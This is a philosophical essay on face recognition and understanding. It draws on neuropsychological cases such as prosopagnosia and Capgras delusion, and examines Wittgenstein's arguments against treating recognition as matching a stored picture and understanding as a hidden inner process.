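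Justine Sergent and Michel Poncet found better evidence against an intact but disconnected system. They showed a patient, PV, eight faces together, and she could not name any of them. When they told her that all eight people had the same occupation, she said they were politicians, named seven and gave specific details about the eighth. These were the first faces she had recognised in fifteen years. She also named eight actors, but no singers or television personalities. When the researchers showed her the faces one at a time afterwards, she recognised none.

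Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton (2023), in *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia using multiple different images*, found something similar when they showed a patient, Herschel, several photographs of the same person. Herschel could not recognise King Charles, Paul McCartney or the politician Priti Patel from any single photograph, but identified each of them when the same photographs of that person appeared together. Five weeks later this happened again with McCartney, but not with Patel. Herschel did not claim to recognise a stranger in either session.

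If the system were intact but disconnected, it is hard to see why more photographs would help. A damaged system could add up several weak signals until they were enough. But there were only four such successes, and Herschel had longer to look at the groups. The researchers also told him during the questioning that each group showed one person. These differences may have helped him, but they would not obviously restore a lost connection.

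### Capgras delusion

People with Capgras delusion can identify a face but believe that the person has been replaced. After a car crash, the British teacher Alan Davies came to believe that his wife Christine had died in it and that the woman living with him was an impostor. The delusion usually accompanies a psychiatric illness such as schizophrenia, but can also follow a brain injury.

In 1990 Hadyn Ellis and Andy Young suggested that the Capgras delusion might be the reverse of prosopagnosia. The part of the system that identifies a face would work, but the part that produces an emotional response to someone familiar would not. A patient would then see a face that looked like his wife's but not have his usual emotional response to her, and might conclude that the woman was an impostor. Ellis and Young predicted that such patients would show no larger skin response to familiar faces than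 to unfamiliar ones.

Ellis, Young and colleagues (1997), in *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion*, tested this in five patients with the delusion, five psychiatric patients without it and five members of the public. Both comparison groups had stronger skin responses to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but the Capgras patients did not. The Capgras patients responded normally to a repeated loud tone, so their skin could respond to other things. The groups were small, but another laboratory found the same lack of difference in a man who believed that his parents were impostors. He did not believe this when he heard them on the telephone.

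*Automatic without autonomic responses to familiar faces* (Ellis, Lewis and colleagues, 2000) complicates the comparison with prosopagnosia. It describes BP, a woman with Capgras delusion whose skin responses did not distinguish familiar faces from unfamiliar ones, but whose results in priming and interference tests were normal. Covert recognition therefore seems to be at least two things, an emotional response and an effect on how people process names, and the second can survive without the first.

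A missing skin response cannot be the whole cause of Capgras delusion either. Tranel, Damasio and Damasio (1995), in *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition*, tested four people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. They recognised familiar faces normally but showed no extra skin response to them, and such patients do not think their relatives are impostors. Ellis and Lewis suggest that people with Capgras delusion may have a further problem with evaluating beliefs, or that the frontal patients may still have the emotional response, with the damage only stopping it from reaching the skin. Coltheart and Davies (2022), in *What is Capgras delusion?*, also hold that the missing response prompts the idea of an impostor but isn't enough to produce the delusion.

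Philosophers disagree about how the patient's experience leads him to believe that the woman is an impostor. Garry Young, in *Amending the revisionist model*, distinguishes two proposals. In the first, the patient has a strange experience and adopts the belief to explain it. In the second, the woman already looks like an impostor to him, and he believes what he sees.

Not every patient with Capgras syndrome identifies faces normally, although the mirror-image account requires it. *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome* (2014) describes JH, a man with dementia who was poor at judging which faces and voices were famous. The researchers considered whether a covert problem had affected his guesses, but his confidence was also low for both faces and voices, which suggests that his conscious recognition was impaired.

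### Is a successful match enough?

Suppose that PH's face recognition system is intact. His brain then matches a politician's face correctly, but he still can't say who it is. A defender of the matching account can reply that PH recognised the politician without being aware of it, because the face affected him in a way that depended on what he had known about the man. The problem with this reply is that PH can do so little as a result. He couldn't greet the politician or say what the man does for a living, and the match shows only in how fast or how easily PH does something else.

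If Farah is right, the defender can more easily reply that PH's brain never completed the match. But this reply needs some way of telling when a match is complete. If a match is complete only when the person can show that he knows who it is, then a complete match is enough for recognition by definition, and the claim is no longer about what happens in the brain. Burton's network doesn't settle when a match is complete either. In PH's case the face recognition unit becomes active while the identity node stays below threshold, so he has recognised the politician if the match happens at the unit but not if it happens at the node.

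Capgras delusion raises the same difficulty. Ellis and Young assume that Davies identifies his wife's face correctly and lacks only the emotional response. The philosopher Philip Gerrans describes the delusion as a failure to match a familiar face to the right individual. So the same patient counts as matching the face on the first account and failing to match it on the second. Ellis and Lewis add to their model a further comparison between the emotional response a person expects and the one that occurs, but admit that nobody knows how it would work.

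Someone who denies that recognition is an inner match can say that PH recognises nobody, and that the effects are traces of his having known these people, much as Russell's man recites a poem without remembering having read it. But PH's reactions depend on whether the face belongs to an actor or a politician, so he has kept more than a vague trace of the past. It would be more accurate to say that he has lost most of an ability and kept a small part of it, which can be true even if he recognised nobody during the test.

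### Does the person's report settle it?

Someone can sincerely report recognising a person and be wrong, because recognising a person requires being right about who they are or about having met them. Pitcher and colleagues showed healthy volunteers photographs of foreign celebrities they were very unlikely to know, and the volunteers claimed to recognise about 5% of them.

It is harder to overrule someone who denies recognising a face. When PH says he doesn't know a face, he isn't hiding anything, and the rest of what he does fits what he says. But his report is a poor guide to whether the face influences him, since he doesn't notice the influence. Davies's denial is different because, although he says that the woman is not Christine, a patient like him can also say that she looks just like his wife. His word could settle whether he recognised her only if it were clear which of these statements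 counted.

In practice the researchers relied on more than a yes or no. Herschel could pick out Keir Starmer by the way he holds his mouth, and PV supplied facts about a politician she could not name. It was clear without skin measurements that both had recognised someone. When PV saw the same faces one at a time and could no longer say anything about them, the researchers counted that as a failure to recognise them, although she had shown minutes earlier that she knew who they were.

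## Why did Wittgenstein deny that recognising is comparing with a stored picture?

People can usually tell from what someone says and does whether she has recognised a face, but when they try to say what recognising is, they easily start talking about a picture in the mind. Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, warns against this false view, "as if recognizing always consisted in comparing two impressions". He worked on the subject from the early 1930s to the late 1940s, mostly in short remarks that give an imagined opponent's objections and his own answers. He seldom sets out premises and conclusions, so readers have had to piece his arguments together from his examples.

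### The desk and the visitor

Wittgenstein asks himself whether he recognised his desk when he came into his room that morning. He would answer "Certainly!", because the desk was not strange to him and a different one would have surprised him. But he thinks it would be misleading to say that an act of recognition took place. Nobody supposes that every time he enters the room, he performs an act of recognition for each thing in it that he has seen hundreds of times before.

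Wittgenstein accepts that there are feelings of familiarity. Someone who returns after many years to an unchanged room may well have one, but it does not follow that he has one every morning when he sees his desk. People may suppose that he does because of the contrast with strangeness. Finding something strange can be a definite experience, and a person may stop short and stare, so it seems that familiar things must produce an opposite experience. This makes an act of recognition seem necessary even when nothing of the kind is noticed.

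Searching for the feeling can also make it seem more common than it is. In the *Brown Book*, dictated to students in Cambridge in 1934 and 1935, Wittgenstein compares the searcher to a man working in his room who starts listening to the faint noise from the street. The man might conclude that the noise had been there during everything he did in the room, although most of the time he had noticed no noise, and what he could have heard kept changing.

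Unlike the desk example, Ruth's meeting with Daniel involves recognition at a particular moment. Wittgenstein discusses a similar case, in which someone enters the room and he recognises the visitor. In most such cases, he says, no comparison with a picture takes place, and all that happens may be that one says "Hello!" People are still inclined to describe this as identifying the visitor by means of a picture, as the police identify a criminal from his photograph. The comparison is easy to believe in because an image often does come just after the recognition, and one sees the man as he stood ten years ago. A person who misplaces that image by a second will think it came first.

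### Fetching cloth from memory

The *Brown Book* gives a simpler, more detailed example. A man shows his assistant a sample of cloth, and the assistant fetches the same material from the shelves from memory. In one version, the assistant pictures the sample, compares several bolts with that image, thinks "too dark" or "too light", and stops at the fifth. In another, he has no image but feels a tension, which relaxes when he reaches the right bolt. In a third, he just looks at five bolts, one after the other, and takes the fifth.

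Wittgenstein argued that if recognising consisted in comparing something with a mental picture, every case of recognising would include such a comparison. But people who look closely find many cases without one. He concluded that recognising does not consist in that comparison, although some cases include one.

An opponent will object that the last version leaves out the essential part, a special experience of comparing or recognising. Wittgenstein replies that a closer look finds many experiences rather than a single special one. People comparing two pieces of cloth hold them together, look from one to the other, move them into a different light, feel doubtful or satisfied, and strain their eyes. Another feeling discovered among these would only add to the list, and could not be what makes them all cases of comparing. He thinks overlapping similarities connect the cases, just as overlapping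 fibres give a rope its strength even though no fibre runs its whole length.

The opponent also objects that the assistant without an image acts like a machine and could bring the wrong bolt of cloth. Both objections also apply to an assistant with an image. The image can come into his mind automatically, and even if he carefully checks the cloth against it, he can still bring the wrong bolt because the image may have changed since he saw the sample.

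A psychologist has a better reply, that the comparison is unconscious. In Bruce and Young's model, the system compares a description of Daniel's face with a stored one before Ruth is aware of anything. The model therefore predicts that she will not notice a comparison, so the appeal to experience cannot refute it.

Wittgenstein distrusted such appeals to unconscious processes. A German who speaks English well may still use German turns of phrase, and listeners are tempted to say that he translates "unconsciously", although he does not first form a German sentence. Wittgenstein thought people likewise imagine that they translate their thoughts from a more primitive scheme of thought. But his example doesn't rule out an unconscious process. The turns of phrase show that the man's German affects his English somehow, and psychologists could run experiments to find out how, as they have done for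 face recognition using priming.

Wittgenstein leaves room for such experiments. When the opponent asks why the assistant brought that bolt, Wittgenstein asks whether this means the cause or the reason. He says it is easy to invent a physiological or psychological hypothesis about the cause, and that testing it is the task of the experimental sciences. A reason, by contrast, would be something the assistant went by, such as an image he had checked the cloth against, and he need not have had one.

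Wittgenstein illustrates this difference with someone who wonders what time it is, pauses, and settles on a quarter past five. Nothing happened that could be called reading the time from an inner clock, except that he named a time without feeling any doubt. A biological clock in his body may well have influenced the guess, which would help to explain why he tends to be right, but he still did not read the time from anything. Likewise, a hidden match in Ruth's brain could be a cause of her recognising Daniel without being her reason for thinking that it is him.

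### A picture of the agreement

Suppose the assistant does have an image and recognises the cloth because it agrees with that image. Wittgenstein asks whether he also has a picture of this agreement, to check that the cloth and the image agree in the right way. There could be such a picture. On other days, the man who gave the order might have wanted cloth slightly darker than the sample. To remind his assistant that today he wants the same colour, he could hand him two identical pieces. The assistant would then have to recognise that the cloth agrees with his image as these pieces agree with each other, and he could use another picture for that.

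A regress follows from two premises:

1. Recognising anything consists in comparing it with a picture and finding that they agree.
2. To use a picture in this way, a person must recognise the agreement.

If both are true, the assistant can never recognise the cloth, since every recognition requires another one first. If he can recognise an agreement without a picture, the general account is false, and he might have recognised the cloth without a picture too. The relaxing of tension can't serve as the sign either, because he would have to recognise it as the kind that goes with the right cloth, and comparing it with an image of that relaxation would start the same regress.

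The regress can also begin with the question of whom the picture shows. Van Rysewyk quotes a passage from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Grammar* that compares being familiar with an object to having its portrait in a mental catalogue. Wittgenstein objects that the portrait would have to be familiar too, because an unfamiliar portrait, even in the right drawer, would mean nothing to whoever found it. If Ruth has an image of a thin young man with a moustache, it helps her to recognise Daniel on the platform only if she first recognises him in the image.

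Wittgenstein also objects to the idea that a familiar face falls into a place prepared for it, like an object sliding into its sheath. Like Plato's wax, this idea seems to avoid the regress because nobody has to look at two things. But a person who sees a familiar face experiences only the face, not a hollow shape waiting for it. The comparison with a jigsaw fails for the same reason. A player says "Of course!" when a piece fits a gap he can see, whereas someone who sees a familiar face has the same attitude without seeing any gap. *Philosophical Grammar* adds that one could imagine an invisible sheath around every object without altering anything in experience. Such a sheath therefore explains nothing about what familiarity is like, although, as with the clock, it might still be part of a hypothesis about causes.

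In a 1968 paper on tacit knowledge, the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a well-known answer to arguments of this kind. He imagined a little man in the head who ties a person's shoes by following a book of instructions. As it stands, this isn't a serious explanation, because it doesn't explain how the little man can read and tie. But a theorist can break the task into smaller instructions until each names an operation so elementary that the nervous system performs it without further instructions.

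Daniel Dennett defended the same strategy in *Brainstorms* (1978). A psychologist may begin with a clever homunculus (a little person inside the person) if he then replaces it with a team of stupider ones, and replaces those with even stupider ones. The homunculi at the lowest level do so little that a machine could replace them. The regress ends there because none of them has to understand anything.

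This answer is an objection to the second premise. A coin mechanism accepts a coin of the right size without recognising that the coin fits. Likewise, Burton's network reaches its threshold without any part of it inspecting how well two photographs agree or needing a picture of their agreement.

So the regress refutes only a comparison that someone has to make, not one that a mechanism carries out. Wittgenstein himself describes a mechanism of this sort in the *Brown Book*. An assistant hears the word "column" and fetches one, and Wittgenstein supposes that training has made the word bring up an image, much as pressing a button brings up an indicator plate. But if training can produce an image automatically, he asks, why shouldn't it produce the fetching automatically, without an image? His point is that the image is dispensable. This is compatible with Fodor and Dennett's use of mechanisms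 to show that inner steps need not involve a second observer, and modern models of face recognition can be consistent with both points.

Some critics have applied the homunculus objection to traces in the brain. Moyal-Sharrock (2009), in *Wittgenstein and the Memory Debate*, describes the neuropsychologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba's version. Memory theorists commonly assume that unconscious mechanisms check traces and reject false ones. Dalla Barba objects that only a conscious subject can select and reject, so these theorists put an unconscious subject inside the conscious one and still have to explain how it remembers. Dennett's answer works here too. A sieve rejects large stones without judging them, and a brain mechanism might likewise suppress traces that lack a feature that true memories usually have.

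Dalla Barba also objects that a trace exists now and nothing in it makes it about the past, and the sieve doesn't resolve this. Russell faced the same difficulty with images, so he added a belief that "this happened". Wittgenstein says that we can tell something is past only by remembering, and Moyal-Sharrock adds that a person has to do the remembering. That is plausible as a description, but it doesn't rule out that a person can date events partly because of how her brain uses its traces.

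### An image without recognition

Van Rysewyk argues that having an image is neither necessary nor sufficient for recognising someone. The example of the visitor who gets an immediate "Hello!" suggests that people sometimes recognise a face without an image. A person might also have an image that matches the face in front of her perfectly but fail to recognise the face because she can't remember whose face the image shows.

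How often images occur bears only on whether they are necessary for recognition, not on whether they are sufficient. Van Rysewyk confuses the two claims when he says that images are exceptional and hence cannot be sufficient. If every image of an old friend brought recognition with it, images would be sufficient even if they came only once a year. The case of the forgotten identity shows that they are not sufficient.

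He also gives an example in which the image doesn't match what is recognised. At a class reunion, someone recognises boredom on the faces around him and can't help thinking how much fun his family had last Christmas. The image follows the recognition, but he could hardly have used it to recognise the boredom.

A defender of matching can concede all this and replace the image with a face recognition unit, which stores a description of a face that no one can call to mind. Forgetting who someone is would then be a match that leads no further. But this brings back the difficulty that PH raised. If a match has to lead to knowing who the person is, or to being able to pick him out, then the match alone is not enough for recognition.

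Whether face recognition units are necessary for recognition is harder to test, because everyone who recognises faces might turn out to have them. But that would show only that human beings recognise faces with their help. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that Ruth has none, and that years of seeing Daniel had trained her visual system to respond to him without storing a description of his face. They would have learned something about how she recognises him, and nobody would conclude that she had never recognised him.

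People count Ruth as having recognised Daniel before they know what mechanism she has, and they would not take it back if the mechanism proved unusual. This weakens the comparison with water that a defender of inner matching might use, since many philosophers hold that a liquid with a quite different composition would not be water, however much it looked like it.

### Must the past leave a trace?

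Even if recognising is not comparing with a picture, Ruth's brain may have kept something from her years with Daniel. In *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology*, from 1946 and 1947, Wittgenstein questions whether it must have. (Some of the remarks also appear in *Zettel*.) He describes recognising a man he saw years ago and remembering his name. In a passage Moyal-Sharrock quotes, he then asks why there must be a cause of this in the nervous system, and why a trace must have been left behind. He suggests that there may be a psychological regularity with no corresponding physiological regularity, and says that if this upsets people's ideas of causality, it is high time that something did.

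He supports the suggestion by imagining two kinds of plant whose seeds do not differ in any way that anyone could use to tell what would grow, though each seed produces its own kind. A botanist could predict the plant only by finding out which plant the seed came from. Memory might work the same way, with the past affecting the present although nothing in between corresponds to it.

Real seeds do not behave like this, and biologists can predict a good deal about a plant from the seed's genes. The imagined case is still not contradictory, but these facts suggest that we would have to investigate, rather than guess, whether anything connects a past meeting with a present recognition.

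A reader can take Wittgenstein's remarks as denying that there is any trace, as denying that the trace is the memory, or as leaving open whether there is one. The first reading has the least support in what he wrote. Most of the passage about the man consists of questions, and elsewhere he says only that it is "perfectly possible" that nothing physiological corresponds to some psychological phenomena. He leaves the question open, though he also says that no supposition seems more natural to him than that no process in the brain is correlated with thinking.

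Ter Hark (2024), in *Wittgenstein's Methodology of Gestalt Psychology*, says Wittgenstein had in mind Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology. Köhler held that experiences and the brain processes beneath them have the same structure. For example, a person looking at a sailor's chart may see the Mediterranean as a strange shape and fail to see Italy, although the outline on the eye is the same as with an ordinary map. Köhler attributed the difference to a different organisation in the brain. According to Ter Hark, Wittgenstein had no objection to physiological explanations, and even suggested some, but he objected to using them to settle what seeing is, since that depends on how people respond to what they see and how they use the word "see".

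On that reading, Wittgenstein is mainly attacking the idea of a copy in his remarks on memory. He gives a good example in his lectures. Suppose that hearing "God Save the King" changes one area of the brain, and that destroying this area stops a person remembering the occasion. This would be no reason to think that the changed area represents "God Save the King" better than it represents "Rule Britannia".

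The example is a good argument against the idea that the brain stores a likeness, but a weaker one against representations in general. A fuel gauge represents the petrol without resembling it. If hearing the two anthems changes the brain in different ways, and each change later leads the person to hum the right tune, then the changes carry information that the rest of the brain uses. On most accounts in cognitive science, that makes them representations.

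There is now evidence that learning to recognise a face leaves lasting changes in the brain. Brain damage that stops a person recognising faces is weak evidence of this, because losing one's eyes would stop it too, and eyes don't store memories of faces. The learned responses of single brain cells to Halle Berry's face and name are better evidence. The claim that there is no trace therefore looks false for people and macaques, though these recordings cannot show that the trace is the memory.

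Norman Malcolm, a philosopher and former student of Wittgenstein's, gave the fullest defence of the remarks in a 1977 book. He thought that people demand a memory trace because they can't accept "action at a distance", in which a past event affects the present with nothing in between. Postulating a trace makes them feel they understand memory, but he called this an illusion of explanation. Wittgenstein had similarly asked why a natural law could not connect the first and last states of a system without covering those in between.

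Moyal-Sharrock defends this with examples of psychological causes, such as ambition that leaves a man lonely. This is a good explanation, and it doesn't mention his brain. But his brain was involved throughout the intervening years, as he cancelled dinners and forgot birthdays, so the explanation doesn't describe a cause acting across a gap.

She also says that nothing physiological connects her trip to Cambodia with her later recollections of it. This is hard to reconcile with her statement that remembering depends on changes to the connections between nerve cells. If the trip caused some of those changes and her recollections depend on them, those changes connect the two physiologically.

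Her defence is stronger where she argues that the trace is not the memory. She draws on the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, who wrote in 2003 that keeping something does not always mean storing it. A filing cabinet stores information that someone has written down. A woman who can still swim after twenty years has kept an ability, but she has not put it anywhere. She has also kept the nerve connections she needs to swim, but those connections are not the ability. Likewise, Ruth has kept the ability to recognise Daniel, with the help of whatever changed in her brain when she spent time with him.

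Moyal-Sharrock goes further than Wittgenstein by proposing that people call something memory only if it takes effort or attention. Finding one's desk familiar would then not involve memory, and neither would much of what psychologists call implicit memory, such as priming. Her proposal is about how to use the word "memory", so psychologists could adopt it without changing their experiments.

### Do brains recognise people?

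The claim that people, not their parts, have abilities leads to Bennett and Hacker's wider complaint that neuroscientists commit a "mereological fallacy" (mereology is the study of parts and wholes) by saying of a brain what makes sense only of the whole creature. In their view, it makes no sense to say that a brain remembers, believes or decides. They rely on Wittgenstein's remark that one can say only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, that it sees or is blind. The word "recognise" gets its use from behaviour that Ruth is capable of and her brain is not, such as greeting Daniel, looking puzzled or pretending not to have noticed him.

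Bennett and Hacker allow scientists to give old words new technical senses. They object that neuroscientists then draw conclusions that follow only from the ordinary senses. If "the brain recognises the face" means that some cells respond differently to that face, the sentence is harmless. But in that sense it doesn't show that something inside Ruth has already recognised Daniel, so it can't explain in that way how she recognises him.

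Dennett and John Searle answered them in a debate published in 2007 as *Neuroscience and Philosophy*. Dennett pointed out that he had long distinguished what a person does from what goes on in the person's parts. He agreed that it would be a mistake to ascribe beliefs in the full sense to parts of a brain, but thought it useful to ascribe something weaker. He argued that parts of the brain do things much like guessing or deciding, and that this discovery justifies stretching the words. He also used the phrase about what behaves like a human being, because it makes resemblance the test and leaves open how much resemblance is enough.

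Searle objected instead that Bennett and Hacker had confused the rules for using a word with the nature of what it names. People learn to use "pain" with the help of behaviour such as groaning, but it doesn't follow that pain consists in groaning or that it can't occur in the brain. Recognising someone might similarly be an event in Ruth's brain, even though others learn of it from her greeting.

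Searle's point is persuasive for pain, since a person can be in agony and keep still, but it is less persuasive for recognition. Ruth can recognise Daniel and hide it, so recognising him is not the same as greeting him. But whether she has recognised him depends on more than the state of her brain at that moment. The man must be Daniel, and she must have met him or at least know who he is. If she had an identical twin who had never heard of Daniel, and some accident put the twin's brain into exactly the same state as Ruth's, the twin would not recognise him, although she might feel sure that she did.

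The dispute is partly about words, and Dennett has the stronger case there. A psychologist who writes that a unit "recognises" a face and then says exactly what the unit does misleads nobody. Bennett and Hacker are right about explanations that leave out what the unit does. "Ruth recognises him because her visual system recognises him" gives no information until someone describes what the visual system does in other terms.

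### The matching accounts that are left

Wittgenstein's arguments count most strongly against the idea that Ruth herself compares Daniel with a stored picture of him and sees that he matches it. People sometimes do this, for instance when they wait at an airport for a stranger whose photograph they have studied. But the idea fails as a general account of recognition, because people often recognise someone without such a picture, and because Ruth could use the picture only if she recognised whom it showed.

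Wittgenstein's arguments don't apply to the claim that a comparison in Ruth's brain causes her to recognise him. That claim doesn't require an inner observer or a picture that she could notice, and in the *Brown Book* Wittgenstein leaves questions of this kind to the sciences. It would take experiments to show that the claim is wrong, as it may be for a network whose training takes the place of any stored description.

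An intermediate claim is that Ruth's recognising Daniel is a match in her brain. The regress argument cannot refute this claim either, but two cases raise difficulties for it. The case of the forgotten identity suggests that a match could occur without recognition, and someone whose brain worked differently could recognise people without having any stored description to match.

A defender of the stored-picture view can avoid the second difficulty by counting as a match any process that makes a response to a face depend on having met that person. But then a cell that has learned to fire in response to Halle Berry counts as matching, and so does a dog that wags its tail when its owner comes home. This makes the claim much harder to refute, but it no longer involves a stored picture or a comparison.

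It still leaves out the setting. Malcolm observed that a smile and a greeting can reveal recognition in one context and mere friendliness in another. If Ruth smiles at everyone who gets off the train, her smile at Daniel doesn't show whether she knows him. If she then asks after his sister by name, it is hard to see why anyone would need to find a further event inside her.

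## Is understanding a process hidden behind what a person says and does?

Understanding seems more likely than recognition to be something hidden. Ruth still understands the railway timetable when she is asleep, and whenever she uses it, she uses only a small part of what she understands. So it is natural to suppose that her understanding is a state inside her and that her correct answers come from it. Wittgenstein examines this idea in the *Philosophical Investigations* by imagining a pupil who is learning to write down series of numbers.

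### How far must the pupil get?

The teacher writes out the figures from 0 to 9 for the pupil to copy. She may guide his hand at first, but the lesson can continue only if he goes on by himself. He might write the figures in a random order. Or he might make a systematic mistake, such as copying 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, and then she will be tempted to say that he has misunderstood. Wittgenstein sees no sharp line between random and systematic mistakes. He adds that a pupil's capacity to learn might end here, since further explanation helps only if the pupil reacts to it in the usual way.

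Suppose this pupil does learn. The teacher shows him how the same digits repeat in the tens, and at some point he carries on correctly by himself. One success in a hundred attempts would not entitle her to say he has mastered the system, but he does not have to reach any particular number of successes either. An opponent may say that no number of successes could be enough, because writing out the series only applies the pupil's understanding, which is the state that the correct numbers come from.

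Wittgenstein suspects that the opponent is thinking of an algebraic formula, which seems to contain the whole series in a few symbols. But people can apply a formula in more than one way. If the teacher adds a second formula to explain how to apply the first, people can apply the second in more than one way too.

### Two ways to continue a series

In a later example, one person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another watches and tries to work out the rule. Suddenly the watcher says "Now I can go on!" He may have thought of the formula

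*a*ₙ = *n*² + *n* − 1

where *n* is a number's place in the series. The fifth number is 25 + 5 − 1 = 29, and the sixth is 36 + 6 − 1 = 41.

A longer formula, which Wittgenstein does not give, fits the same five numbers:

*b*ₙ = *n*² + *n* − 1 + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5)

In each of the first five places one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero. In the sixth place the product is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, so the sixth number is 41 + 120 = 161. Multiplying the product by a constant *k* makes the sixth number 41 + 120*k*, so a suitable *k* will produce any number. For example, *k* = 1/120 gives 42.

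If the watcher writes 41, he is not following the formula that gives 161. But adding one more bracket, (*n* − 6), produces a formula that also gives 41 and then gives 775 instead of 55. We can build another such formula however far he continues, so any finite run of right answers fits infinitely many rules. He could also have guessed the answers or copied them from somebody. Giving the right answers therefore cannot by itself amount to understanding the principle of the series.

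Thinking of the formula isn't enough either. Suppose a pupil thinks of *n*² + *n* − 1 but believes that *n*² means twice *n*. He will write 2, 5, 8, 11, 14. The teacher can tell him to multiply *n* by itself, but this will help only if he understands multiplication.

The watcher does not need a formula either. He might look at the differences between the numbers, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and expect the next difference to be 12. He might already know the series, as most people know 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. He might feel that it is easy, a feeling Wittgenstein compares to a light, quick intake of breath. These cases need not share any one experience, just as the ways of fetching cloth from memory need not.

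If the understanding is not among these experiences, perhaps it is a process hidden behind them. Wittgenstein asks how it could be hidden from a man who said "Now I understand" because he understood. But as with recognition, a subpersonal process could cause him to speak without his knowing of it. Wittgenstein also asks a harder question. Even if something did happen in every case of understanding, why should that be the understanding? It might instead be a cause or an effect of it.

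Wittgenstein suggests that the circumstances are the important thing behind the formula. The watcher has learnt algebra and has used formulas like this one before, and people with that history usually continue correctly. In those circumstances, the watcher is right to say that he can go on. Wittgenstein says that these words are more like a signal, and that other people judge from what the watcher does next whether he used it correctly. The watcher doesn't mean that he has learnt algebra, and he isn't predicting his next move from past experience of his own thoughts.

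Even then they may have to decide what his performance shows. If the watcher hesitates and cannot continue, they might say that he was wrong, or that he could have continued a moment earlier but has since lost track. If a doorbell interrupted him, they would probably choose the second explanation. If he has never managed to continue any series, they would have less reason to think he could have continued this one.

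### States, processes and abilities

Ordinary questions about time also suggest that understanding is unlike a mental process such as a pain getting worse. A man can be in continuous pain from Monday to Wednesday, and a doctor can ask when it eased. He can also have understood a word since Monday, but it would be odd to say he has understood it continuously, or to ask when his understanding eased. Wittgenstein similarly asks whether someone knows how to play chess all the time or only while making a move and, if only then, whether he knows the whole of chess during each move.

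People sometimes answer that the knowledge is a state of a mental apparatus, perhaps the brain, which explains what the person says and does. Wittgenstein objects that such a state ought to have two different criteria, what the apparatus does and how it is built. Someone would have to be able to find out how it is built without watching what it does. For example, a mechanic can find out whether a car will reach a hundred miles an hour by driving it or by examining the engine.

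Ruth's colleagues find out whether she knows the timetable by asking her about trains. If one of them explains her answers by a state of her mental apparatus but can't say anything about how that apparatus is built, he has only repeated that she can answer. Neuroscientists might one day describe how it is built, but people use the words "understand" and "recognise" without that description.

Wittgenstein instead connects "understand" with "can" and "is able to", and with mastering a technique. This fits how people talk about how long someone understands something, since a chess player does not lose the ability to play between moves. It also explains how the watcher can understand an endless series in a moment. He acquires an ability, which does not require running through every number, so he may have understood even if he dies before writing 41.

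The comparison has limits. A pupil who has memorised the first thousand terms can write them out without understanding the series, and an imagined machine that looks up every answer in a stored table would present the same difficulty on a larger scale. A defender can reply that understanding the series also includes being able to explain it and spot someone else's mistake. But then it is harder to say which abilities a person must have, and Wittgenstein gives no list.

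He advises, "Try not to think of understanding as a 'mental process' at all." He accepts that some mental processes are characteristic of understanding. He also counts hearing a tune as a mental process, but he denies that understanding is one.

### Is this behaviourism?

If understanding is an ability and other people judge it by behaviour, Wittgenstein may seem to have reduced the mind to behaviour. Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, compares an extreme form of this idea, logical behaviourism, with a project in mathematics. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead treated numbers as sets, so that the number two became the set of all two-membered sets. Logical behaviourists similarly hoped to translate all talk about mental events into talk about what people do or would do.

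Wittgenstein offers no such translation of "understands". The circumstances he appeals to include a person's education, and he never claims that anyone could list them all. He also gives weight to what people say about themselves. An opponent points out that he knows which series he means without checking how he has applied the formula so far. Wittgenstein agrees that the opponent is not reporting an observation, but denies that he must therefore be observing an inner state. A consistent behaviourist would struggle to explain why the opponent does not need to watch himself before saying which series he means.

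Later in the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein has an opponent ask whether he is a behaviourist in disguise. He answers that he does not want to deny mental processes. He thinks the mistake comes earlier, when people speak of processes and states but leave their nature undecided, assuming that somebody will find out more about them one day. This already commits them to a certain way of looking at the matter, and anyone who objects to it seems to be denying that people have minds. Schroeder, in *Wittgenstein and His Legacy*, describes Wittgenstein's target as an "inner-object model" of mental occurrences, which he regards as a kind of dualism. A person can reject that model and still accept that Ruth has thoughts she keeps to herself.

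However, a weaker form of the charge is harder to dismiss. Putnam notes that by the 1960s most defenders of logical behaviourism had given up on translation and claimed only that some links between mental words and behaviour follow from what the words mean. Wittgenstein does seem to accept such links. By that definition he may be a logical behaviourist, but a logical behaviourist in this sense does not have to deny that people have inner lives.

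### What the remarks imply

Readers who agree that Wittgenstein was not a crude behaviourist still disagree about what he thought understanding is. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, in a commentary on the *Investigations* that they began publishing in 1980, emphasise his comparison of understanding with ability. On their reading, to understand a rule is to be able to apply it, explain it and correct mistakes in using it. They also argue that no inner state is needed to connect a rule with its correct applications, because the rule already determines them. For example, it is part of the meaning of *n*² + *n* − 1 that the sixth term is 41, so someone who sincerely insists that it is 161 does not understand the formula.

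In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke reads the same passages as a threat to the idea that anybody means anything. Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" she has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she should have answered 5. All her past answers fit both addition and quus, just as the number series fits both formulas.

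Kripke then looks for another fact about her that rules out quus. She may have told herself to count two heaps of marbles together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" as well. She may be disposed to say 125, but she is also disposed to make mistakes when she is tired, and nobody thinks that her mistakes are correct answers to a different sum. According to Zalabardo, Kripke finds in Wittgenstein the general conclusion that no mental state occurring at a particular moment can determine which things accord with it and which conflict with it. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that there is no such fact, but holds that people may still say she means addition, roughly when her answers agree with theirs often enough.

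The *Investigations* gives some support to Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. In one example, a pupil who has learnt to add two continues 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands "add two" as other people would understand "add two up to 1000, four up to 2000, and so on". But a little later Wittgenstein calls the resulting paradox a misunderstanding, because there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it. This is strong evidence against Kripke's reading, though it does not by itself answer his sceptic.

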